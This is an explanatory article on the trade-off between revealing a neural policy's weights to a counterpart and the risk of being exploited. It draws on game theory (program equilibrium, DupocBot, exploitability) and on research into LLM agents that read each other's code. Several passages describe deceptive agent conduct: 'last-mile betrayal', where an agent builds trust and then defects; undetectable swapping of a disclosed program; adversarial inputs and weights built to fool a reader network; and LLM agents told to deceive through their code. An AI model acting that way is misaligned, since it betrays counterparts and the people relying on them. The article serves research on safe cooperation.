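# Revealing a neural policy to a counterpart: exploitation risk against cooperative gain

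## Policies, weights and what it means to reveal them

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. A chess program's policy takes the position on the board and returns a move. A bargaining agent's policy takes the offers so far and returns an acceptance, a refusal or a counter-offer. A policy may return a single action or a probability for each action. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses a general form, which maps an agent's whole history of information to a probability distribution over its actions.

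An agent reveals its policy when it gives another agent, its counterpart, the means to work out what the policy will do. A counterpart that can check what the agent will do has grounds for trusting it, but can also look for cases where the policy chooses badly, which gives the agent a reason to refuse. Much of the difficulty arises because the most capable policies are now neural networks, and nobody can tell what a network will do just by reading its weights.

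### How weights fix a policy

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The observation enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible action. Training adjusts the weights over many games or examples until the scores lead to good actions.

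The policies in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) are small networks, each with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units and a total of 8,964 adjustable numbers. A large language model has many billions, but the principle is the same. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that the weights and the architecture (which units feed into which) together determine what the network does on every possible input, including inputs nobody has thought of.

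The network is often only part of the agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent based on a language model into the model itself, a harness that converts the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. The harness may also delay an action until a person approves it. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave differently, and an agent that publishes its weights but keeps its harness private has not revealed its whole policy. Similarly, Go programs use a network to guide a search through possible continuations, and the move they play depends partly on how long they search.

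Having the weights is also very different from understanding them. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that current training methods produce systems whose engineers often cannot follow their reasoning, except through the text the systems emit along the way. Language models might eventually be able to interpret the weights. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gives a language model the 1,218 weights of a small game-playing network and asks what the network will do. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that a successful edit to a network may come from search rather than understanding.

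For now, the holder of a weights file mainly gains the ability to run the network in private, on any input and as often as it likes, and to calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. Checking an agent and attacking it both consist largely of these operations.

### Describing, watching and disclosing

An agent could try to earn trust with less effort by describing itself, but a false description is as easy to give as a true one. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, and Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to have finished a job when it has not. Seeing the agent's outputs is better. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, treats being able to query a system as the minimum an auditor needs, because the answers are concrete evidence about that particular system.

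But they are evidence only about the inputs that came up. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider an agent B that sees only how agent A's program behaves on a set of test inputs. A's owner can substitute a program that matches the original on every test input but behaves differently on the rest, and B cannot tell the two apart. The paper calls this an undetectable deviation. Testing can deter it only if A's program cannot distinguish the real situation from a test. Reid and colleagues describe a version that can happen without formal testing, which they call last-mile betrayal. An agent builds trust by behaving well through a run of dealings, then defects when the stakes are highest, so a clean record in small transactions does not rule out betrayal.

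With the weights, B can thoroughly test how the network responds to situations B can foresee, including high-stakes ones, before they arise. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so even full disclosure can't guarantee B how the network will behave.

Security researchers classify these situations by level of access. Playing against a policy and seeing its moves is black-box access. Running its network on chosen inputs is gray-box access, and seeing the weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) is white-box access. Usage varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts freely chosen queries as black-box access and includes the ability to train the model further in white-box access.

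White-box access between agents that deal with each other is still mostly a proposal. Reid and colleagues list it as a standing risk that one organization cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another's agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that agents able to read each other's code could in theory establish trust that way, but that the idea had yet to find practical applications. An agent built on a model with public weights is a partial exception, because much of its policy is public whether or not its owner intended that. A counterpart would still have to know which model the agent uses.

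### Games, best responses and the Prisoner's Dilemma

How B uses A's weights depends on B's goals, and game theory classifies situations by how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, the players rank all outcomes identically, as when one owner assigns several agents a joint task. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, and *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (2024) compares them to working together on a bigger cake and then fighting over the slices. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

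B's best response to A's policy π_A is any policy π that maximizes B's expected payoff, u_B(π, π_A). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when π_A is fixed, A becomes part of B's environment, and finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. In a zero-sum game, B's best response also minimizes A's expected payoff. In a mixed-motive game it may not, and B may do best with a policy that gives A a high payoff.

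The standard example of a mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A and B act for two firms that have agreed to exchange data overnight. Each can send the real data (cooperate) or a worthless file (defect). Preparing the real data lowers the sender's payoff by 1, and receiving it raises the recipient's payoff by 3. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
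|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if B defects, and the same holds for B. Two players who know nothing of each other's choice therefore both defect and get 0, though both would have got 2 by cooperating.

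Revealing a policy helps A only if the policy gives B a reason to cooperate. If B learns from the file that A always cooperates, B's best response is to defect and take 3. If A cooperates only on good evidence that B will too, B's best response is to cooperate, because B then gets 2 instead of 0. Conditional policies like this one underlie program equilibrium, a pair of programs that can read each other, where neither player gains by submitting a different program. The literature on program equilibrium mostly assumes that both sides can read each other and that reading takes no resources, as *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes, but neither assumption is safe for neural networks.

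### One file, two uses

In the data exchange, suppose A is a neural network that reads B's message and any attached evidence before deciding which file to send. A's owner gives B the weights. B runs the network on the message it intends to send, attaching proof that its own real data are on the way, and finds that A cooperates. B then runs the network without the proof and finds that A defects. B now has a good reason to cooperate, and both sides receive a payoff of 2.

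B can go on to try the message without the proof in ten thousand wordings and formats, and use the weights to calculate which changes raise the network's score for cooperating. If one version makes A send the real data, B sends the worthless file, gets 3 and leaves A with −1. Such a message is an adversarial input, an observation chosen to make a network err. Reid and colleagues use the term policy exploitation for the general practice of identifying a flaw in a counterpart and building a strategy around it. The honest check and the search for a flaw use the same weights and the same operations, so A's owner cannot hand over the weights for one purpose only.

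Auditors also face this overlap and welcome it. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access partly because it allows stronger attacks, which reveal failures that a developer can then repair. B, however, has no duty to report what it finds. The damage may also extend beyond the data exchange. If the same network sets A's prices or deals with other customers, the file exposes those decisions too.

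### What disclosure assumes

All of this assumes that the weights A's owner hands over are the ones A will use. Theorists can simply stipulate this. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, assume that every agent comes with a valid copy of its own source code and that each side can see fully how the other operates. In practice, A's owner could send B a cooperative network and run a different one. Hammond and colleagues raise this worry, noting that people who deploy agents might claim to run one kind of agent while using another.

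As a partial remedy, A's owner can publish a cryptographic commitment, a string computed from the weights that ties the owner to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines such a scheme as binding if nobody can feasibly produce a second model that fits the same commitment. Each time the network acts, the owner supplies a proof that the output came from the committed weights. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves effort by checking only a sample of paths through the network.

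*Sable* (2026), a proof system for large language models with public weights, gives an idea of how much data and time a more thorough check now requires. Its proofs for three models are 106 to 477 MiB, and verifying one takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. That seems tolerable for an occasional large transaction but unworkable for agents that trade many times a second.

Such a proof also covers only the network's calculation. It does not show that A's harness passed on B's message faithfully or carried out the action the network chose. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) makes the same point about commerce between software agents, where verifiable evidence can distinguish real restraint from mere claims of it, but only within a clearly defined boundary.

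The weights must also stay fixed after disclosure. Some agents keep learning while they operate, which changes their policies. If A keeps training, B's check goes out of date, and any flaw B has found may disappear. A's owner could publish the new weights after every update, which would renew B's assurance but also let B search them for new flaws.

### The argument against disclosure

Granted those assumptions, the case for secrecy runs as follows.

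1. Strong policies have exploitable flaws.
2. Disclosing the weights makes the flaws cheaper to find.
3. Training does not remove them.
4. A counterpart will have reason to use them.
5. The loss from exploitation outweighs the gain from cooperation.

If all five hold, an agent should keep its weights to itself.

Whether the flaws exist is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence that they do is the successful attacks on Go programs. The premise about effort concerns how much harder the flaws are to find without the weights. If a counterpart can find them just by playing, secrecy protects A very little, so A would lose little by disclosing its weights, though it would be no safer. The premise about training matters because an agent that could repair its flaws first could then disclose its weights without worrying about exploitation.

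B always has a reason to use a flaw in a zero-sum game, but in a common-interest game it would do so only by mistake. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, B has a reason because using the flaw raises its payoff from 2 to 3, but the prospect of further dealings with A or a contract with penalties might outweigh that gain.

The last premise looks the least secure given the payoffs above. Compared with mutual defection, A gains 2 if disclosure brings cooperation and loses 1 if it brings exploitation, so secrecy is better only if exploitation is more than twice as likely as cooperation. The premise becomes more plausible when a flaw affects more than the one exchange, or when A could have won B's trust by revealing less. Reid and colleagues mention that an agent can certify a single claim, such as having sufficient funds, without showing its account balance. If such a certificate would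 satisfy B, A can get the cooperative gain without disclosing the weights, and disclosing them would only add the risk of exploitation.

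## The cooperative gain from agents that can read each other

How much A can gain by revealing a conditional policy depends on what two agents can achieve when each can read the other. Game theorists have proved that ordinary computer programs can achieve a great deal this way, sometimes at no risk to the program that reveals itself. The results for neural networks are much weaker.

### The program game

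Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, set out the standard model. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program. Each program then returns an action, or a probability for each action, and the players receive the payoffs of the original game. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's early work on computers. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with themselves.

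Choosing a program is a move in a larger game, the program game. Write U_A(p_A, p_B) for A's expected payoff when the players submit programs p_A and p_B. The pair is a program equilibrium if

U_A(p_A, p_B) ≥ U_A(p, p_B) for every program p,

and the same holds for B. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone, except that the choices are now programs. The change matters because B's program reads A's. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, A can switch from cooperating to defecting and B's action stays as it was. In the program game, A's switch changes the text that B's program reads, so B's action may change too.

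Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in the program game when played by two programs that ignore each other. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium, even though mutual readability makes better outcomes possible.

### CliqueBot

Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that later writers call CliqueBot:

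```
if the other program's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Suppose both owners in the data exchange submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs send the real data and each side gets 2. If B's owner submits any other program, the texts differ and A's CliqueBot defects. B then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. The same reasoning applies to A, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Neither program has to predict what the other will do, because each only compares the two texts.

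CliqueBot is also safe to publish, because B's owner can make it cooperate only by submitting the same text, which cooperates in return.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects over any difference, even an extra space in B's file. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this kind very brittle. The problem would be worse for neural networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights file but not the network's output on any input, and CliqueBot would still defect. Two owners who trained their networks separately would almost never end up with the same file, so they would have to agree on one in advance.

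Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text, so opponents that act alike get the same treatment. If two such programs only ran each other, neither would ever finish. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, describes a known way to avoid this. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise it predicts what the opponent will do against it and does the same. Two of these programs stop after a number of nested runs proportional to 1/ε, and they cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program still cooperates with probability ε, which lowers its average payoff in the data exchange by ε, a negligible loss when ε is one in a thousand.

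### DupocBot and the proof of cooperation

Critch and colleagues designed a program that removes even this small loss. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", contains a proof checker, a routine that decides whether a string of symbols is a valid proof of a given statement. It works as follows:

```
for every string of at most k characters:
    if the string proves "the opponent cooperates with me": cooperate
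if no string does: defect
```

If the opponent always cooperates, its code is one line long and a proof that it cooperates is easy to write, so DupocBot finds one and cooperates. If the opponent always defects, no valid proof of cooperation exists, so DupocBot defects. The limit k on proof length must be large enough for the proofs to fit. Ten characters are too few to prove anything useful about another program, but a billion characters, or roughly 200,000 pages, is plenty for simple cases.

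When DupocBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate once k is large enough. This outcome is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen, around 95% guessed that both programs would run out of proofs to check and defect.

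The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X itself. Here X is "both copies cooperate". The system can prove the required statement from DupocBot's code, because if a short enough proof of X exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The argument below ignores the limit on proof length at first.

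1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, both copies cooperate".
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can verify that proof, and so can prove that L has one. Combining this with L itself gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. Both copies search for exactly such a proof. They find it and cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if L has a proof, both copies cooperate. But that is what L asserts, so these steps amount to a proof of L.
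5. L therefore has a proof, and both copies cooperate.

The sentence L refers to itself, so the argument avoids an endless chain of predictions about predictions. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program must eventually stop searching. Critch and colleagues therefore use a version for bounded proofs, which holds for every k above some threshold.

### Why DupocBot can be public

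DupocBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. So in the data exchange it can get 0, 2 or 3, but never −1. A program with this property is called unexploitable.

The argument holds regardless of what the opponent knows or how hard it has searched. B could try ten thousand wordings of a message on a neural network until one worked, but even if B uses the full source code to search through ten thousand programs, DupocBot will defect against every one that defects. B can get 3 only by defecting while A cooperates, so the most B can get is 2, which it gets by submitting DupocBot. Two DupocBots with a large enough k are therefore in program equilibrium.

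The guarantee depends on the checker being sound and on the text that A reads being the program B actually runs. It also depends on what the agent does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues define a mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. By the same Löb argument, two CupodBots with a large k find a proof of defection and defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous and never exploits anyone.

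CupodBot also does badly against DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved this, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specify, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length, so when the two programs meet, their searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This result holds for every k, and Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

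Whether an agent can safely reveal itself depends partly on what it does when it cannot tell what the other agent will do. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider moving from policies like CupodBot's to policies like DupocBot's.

DupocBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs than CliqueBot does. For instance, it cooperates with a program that looks for a proof of the weaker claim "if I cooperate, the opponent does too", although the two have different code. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version, which cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies of this version both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. This version is relevant to neural policies because they often return probabilities.

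DupocBot is safe because it cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will too. It may therefore defect against a cooperative opponent whose code is too tangled for a proof of at most k characters. Searching strings in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the search order does not affect their results. If the programmer arranges for the right proof to come up first, both programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

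### Which outcomes commitments can sustain

CliqueBot and DupocBot aim at mutual cooperation, but conditional programs can support many other outcomes. In Tennenholtz's general construction, each player's program contains an agreed plan and a list of punishments. If all the programs' texts match, each program plays its part of the plan. If one player submits something else, the other programs hold that player's payoff as low as they can. This lowest level is the player's individually rational payoff. In the data exchange it is 0, since either side can always defect. Any plan that gives each player at least this much is a program equilibrium, because no player can get a higher payoff by breaking the plan.

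Tennenholtz's result covers plans in which the players randomize independently. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended it to plans in which they need to randomize together. In one of its examples, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. The fair and efficient plan is to toss a coin for who fights, which gives each player 5 on average. Without a shared coin, if both fight with the same probability, the best they can do is an average of 3⅛ each, with that probability set to 5/8.

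Kalai and colleagues replace the coin with a calculation. Each player commits to a plan and a random number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the commitment devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select the outcome. As long as one player's number is uniformly random, the fractional part is too, so the other player cannot bias it. If the plans differ, each device plays a punishment chosen in advance. With these devices, a two-player game has an equilibrium for every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least their individually rational level, a result known as the commitment folk theorem. The commitments are voluntary, since a player can instead choose an action directly and hide it from the other's device.

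To prevent contradictions, a device in this model responds to the other player's device rather than to the action that device will produce. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The prices are always well defined if each advertisement instead specifies a price for every advertisement the other shop might place.

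In the data exchange, the theorem allows very unfair outcomes. Suppose the agreed plan is that B always cooperates and A cooperates one time in three. A then expects 3 − 1/3, or about 2.67, and B expects −1 + 1, which is 0. B has no reason to break the plan, because the punishment would also leave it with 0. A's equilibrium payoff can therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 2.67, including the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

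Agents that can read each other still have to settle on one equilibrium among many. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a property sale that goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same contract out of a large stack. They think the buyer and seller are fairly likely to choose the same one if they can talk first, even though nothing said is binding. Such talk can help A and B choose which program to submit even when it gives B no reason to trust A.

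### From programs to parameters

These results concern programs with explicit conditions. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace the programs with numbers, so that the players can learn by small adjustments as neural networks do. Each player i chooses a parameter θ_i and cooperates with probability

p_i = σ(θ_i + γθ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ_j is the other player's parameter, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter, with 0 meaning no response. If γ is positive, a player who raises its own parameter also makes the other more likely to cooperate, which is a gradual version of "I cooperate if you do".

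Each player learns by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving its parameter a little in whichever direction raises its own payoff. The question is whether this selfish process leads towards cooperation. In the data exchange, cooperating costs A 1 and B's cooperation brings A 3, so A's expected payoff is

u_A = 3p_B − p_A.

Start with both parameters at 0, where each player cooperates half the time. The slope of σ at 0 is 1/4. If A raises θ_A by a small amount d, its own probability of cooperating rises by about d/4 and B's rises by about γd/4. A's payoff changes by

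3(γd/4) − d/4 = (d/4)(3γ − 1).

This is positive exactly when γ is greater than 1/3. Above that threshold, a selfish learner moves towards cooperation, because it gains more from the extra cooperation it draws from B than it loses by cooperating more.

For a general game, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting the other, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. Todorov and colleagues show that, provided R + T − P − S is positive, the threshold is

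γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

With the running payoffs this is (3 + 0 − 2 + 1) / (2 + 3 − 0 + 1) = 2/6, or 1/3 again. With the most common payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), it is 3/7. In experiments that ran the learning process at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starts for each, learners switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted value in all four games tested.

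The threshold determines only the direction in which learning starts, so cooperation may not be stable once the players reach it. Todorov and colleagues limited the parameters to the range from −5 to 5 and tested whether either player could gain by leaving the corner where both are at 5. With the standard payoffs, neither could at γ = 1.5, but at γ = 0.7, still well above 3/7, a player could gain about 1.

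The same thing happens in the data exchange. With γ = 0.7 and both parameters at 5, both sides cooperate almost all the time and each gets a payoff of 2. If B lowers its parameter to −4.25, B cooperates only 32% of the time, but A still cooperates 88% of the time because its response to B's parameter is too weak to outweigh its own inclination to cooperate. B's expected payoff rises to about 2.33, while A's falls to about 0.08. B can therefore exploit A even though A conditions its behavior on B's description. DupocBot rules this out by design, but here whether B can exploit A depends on how strongly A responds.

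### Whether learners find cooperation

In this first model γ is fixed, so the players don't have to learn to respond to each other. Todorov and colleagues also tried a neural version, with p_i = σ(αθ_i + βθ_j + h), where h is the output of a small network with four hidden units. The network receives only squares and products of the parameters, so it does not affect the direction of learning near the starting point. The ratio β/α replaces γ, and the threshold is the same. The players then learned α, β and the network's weights as well as their own parameters.

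When learning started from α = 1 and β = 1.5, above the threshold, the players reached high payoffs. When it started from α = 0 and β = 0, they often failed to find cooperation, even though the network could represent conditional cooperation. This is probably because a player's parameter has almost no effect on anyone's behavior at that starting point, so the player gains little by raising it.

Hutter's experiments, published five years earlier, fit this pattern. The agents repeatedly played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, adjusting their policies after each round. Each could predict how the other would play against it, but had to act without predicting at least one time in a thousand to avoid an endless loop of predictions. Simple gradient learners always ended in mutual defection, but agents robustly reached mutual cooperation when they accounted for how their own changes would affect the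 other's learning.

The more sophisticated learners did not do well in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each prefers that the other swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Each learner tried to push the other into swerving, and sometimes both went straight. Being able to predict each other helped them cooperate when there was one obvious good outcome, but not when they had to agree on who would give way.

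These models are still very small. In the work of Todorov and colleagues, each player reads a description consisting of a single number, or a handful of numbers in the neural version. This is far less input than a network would receive if it read another network's full set of weights.

### Source code in place of weights

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it is so difficult for one network to read another's weights. First, a modern policy may have millions or billions of weights, and a network that reads them all needs an enormous input layer. If the other network has to read the first in turn, it must be larger still, and each has to keep growing to accommodate the other. Second, many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. A reader would have to learn that two files that differ only in the order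 of their units are the same policy, and according to the paper there is currently no workable way to do this. That may be too pessimistic for tiny networks, since the language model that Crayton tested could usually identify their behavior even after such changes.

Lin and colleagues avoid both problems by writing policies as source code, which is far more compact than weights and which language models can read. A language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) receives the other agent's program and writes a program in response. The system runs the two together, reports any errors and the payoffs to the model, and prompts it for an improved version. The agents take turns, and at the end the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

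Agents using the method reached the best outcome almost immediately in three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, including one with heavy penalties for failing to coordinate. The method was less reliable in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Some runs came close to the best known score, but average performance swung widely and fell towards the end.

None of these tasks gave either agent a reason to exploit the other. The language model also reads the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished program does not read it. The method is therefore a way to find a best response, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the best response to a program that cooperates unconditionally is to defect. The results support using source code as a readable format for policies, but provide little evidence about whether reading it leads selfish agents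 to cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, come closer to that question. They first tested how well language models understand strategic code, using 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models were noticeably worse at predicting programs that use randomness.

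The researchers then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other, over ten rounds of rewriting. Before each rewrite, an agent could inspect its opponent's program from the previous round. The programs also received the opponent's code as input. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped, including through the presentation or logic of their code.

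The deceptive and purely selfish agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which more successful types become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could sustain itself. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the purely selfish agents took over.

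It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it could punish a defection in the next round without reading the opponent's code. The agents seem to have relied on this. Their programs used the opponent's code most at the start, and over time the agents switched to simple strategies that react to the opponent's past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter's work as evidence that transparent learning agents do not converge on cooperation, but in Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma only the simple learners failed to do so.

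### A reader without a proof

DupocBot is safe to reveal because it cooperates only when it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate. A neural network that reads another network's weights and judges whether it will cooperate has no comparable guarantee. Its judgment may be accurate on its training examples and still be wrong about others. Weights built to look cooperative could probably fool the network. This is an inference from the results above, since none of these experiments tested such a network against deceptive weights.

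We should expect this because B's owner chooses what A reads. Suppose A's reader is right about 88% of policies, like the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test. A might accept an occasional loss if the policies came at random, but B's owner can search for a policy that defects and that A's reader mistakes for a cooperator. If A has revealed its own weights, B's owner can privately run the reader on one candidate after another. B's owner can also train a candidate both to defect in the exchange and to score well with A's reader. B's weights file then serves as an adversarial input to A, as a carefully worded message did earlier.

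Some evidence points the other way. The agents that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed to deceive gained little from it. But these agents were writing readable code for other language models in a repeated game, where a victim could retaliate in the next round. They also had no access to the reader's weights and made only ten attempts.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always deceive each other in this way, deviating undetectably to any action they like, the only pure program equilibria are those that lead to the pure equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the data exchange, that outcome is mutual defection. B would always prefer to substitute a defecting program that looks cooperative, and A, knowing this, would have no reason to cooperate with any program it reads. The same paper shows that a version of DupocBot that works from partial information about its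 opponent can also be exploited.

A's owner could try to combine the two approaches by having a network suggest proofs that B will cooperate and a sound checker decide whether to accept them. Even if B fooled the network, the checker would reject an invalid proof, so A would remain unexploitable. But if B is a large neural network, a proof about its behavior may be too long to find or may not exist in any usable form. A would then defect even if B would have cooperated. A would be safe, but it would get 0, the same as if neither side had revealed anything.

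## Exploitability: what a policy can lose by being known

An agent that reveals a neural policy without a safeguard like DupocBot's risks being exploited by its counterpart. Game theorists can quantify that risk in zero-sum games, which isolate the loss from disclosure because they offer no gain from cooperation.

### The formula

Suppose A expects B to find whatever reply hurts it most. A can then choose the policy whose worst result is the least bad, and B can do the same. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It states that if both players may randomize, these two cautious calculations give the same number:

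max over π_A of [min over π_B of u_A(π_A, π_B)] = min over π_B of [max over π_A of u_A(π_A, π_B)].

This number is the value of the game for A, written v_A, and the value for B is v_B = −v_A. A policy that guarantees its player at least the value is a minimax strategy. The exploitability of A's policy is

e(π_A) = max over π of u_B(π, π_A) − v_B.

The first term is what B's best response earns against A's policy. Exploitability is never negative, because B can always get v_B by playing a minimax strategy. It is zero exactly when A's policy is a minimax strategy. If B knows the policy and plays a best response, A's payoff is v_A − e(π_A).

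### Rock-paper-scissors and private randomness

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. Suppose A plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. B's possible replies earn the following on average:

- Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25.
- Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.
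- Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, so it earns 1/4 − 1/2 = −0.25.

B's best response is to play paper every time, and A's exploitability is 0.25 a round. If A instead plays each action a third of the time, every reply earns 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so A loses nothing by publishing this uniform policy.

Published exploitability figures are not always on the same scale. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) adds the two gains to get 0.5. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) averages them to get 0.25.

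Uniform play is safe here only because the three actions are symmetric. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports that a best response to a player that picks its actions uniformly at random gains 0.4583 a hand in Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, and 2.3736 in the slightly larger Leduc poker.

Even the uniform policy is safe only if B cannot predict A's random draws. Computers usually produce these draws from a seed, a starting number that a generator expands into a sequence of random-looking numbers. If B has A's seed and the generator's code, B can calculate A's next action and win every round, so A loses 1 a round instead of 0. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses this game to distinguish learning an agent's probabilities from learning the action it will draw.

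A weights file normally gives B only the probabilities of A's moves, because each move is sampled outside the network. A's owner can therefore publish the weights and keep the random seed secret. The owner could later prove that a move came from the published probabilities by releasing the random numbers used to draw it, as long as later moves use new ones.

Choosing uniformly among three actions takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, random bits per round, so a thousand rounds of a repeated game take about 1,585. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, prove that if equilibrium play in a zero-sum game requires randomness, the amount required grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A player with less is exploitable by an opponent with unlimited computing power, who can use the player's past moves to narrow down the random seed until the remaining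 moves are nearly predictable. Against an opponent with realistic computing power, a short secret seed and a cryptographic generator are enough, provided that secure generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.

In a zero-sum game, A can disclose its policy and still be guaranteed the value of the game if and only if the policy is a minimax strategy and its random draws stay private. Chess and Go have minimax strategies that use no randomness, because the players take turns and see the whole board, but these strategies are hard to find.

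### Why trained networks fall short

Finding a minimax strategy is routine for small games. Conitzer describes how to write the problem as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The solving time grows moderately with the size of the payoff table, which has only nine cells for rock-paper-scissors. But in a game with many successive moves, each row of the table is a complete plan for every situation that could arise, so the table becomes too large to use.

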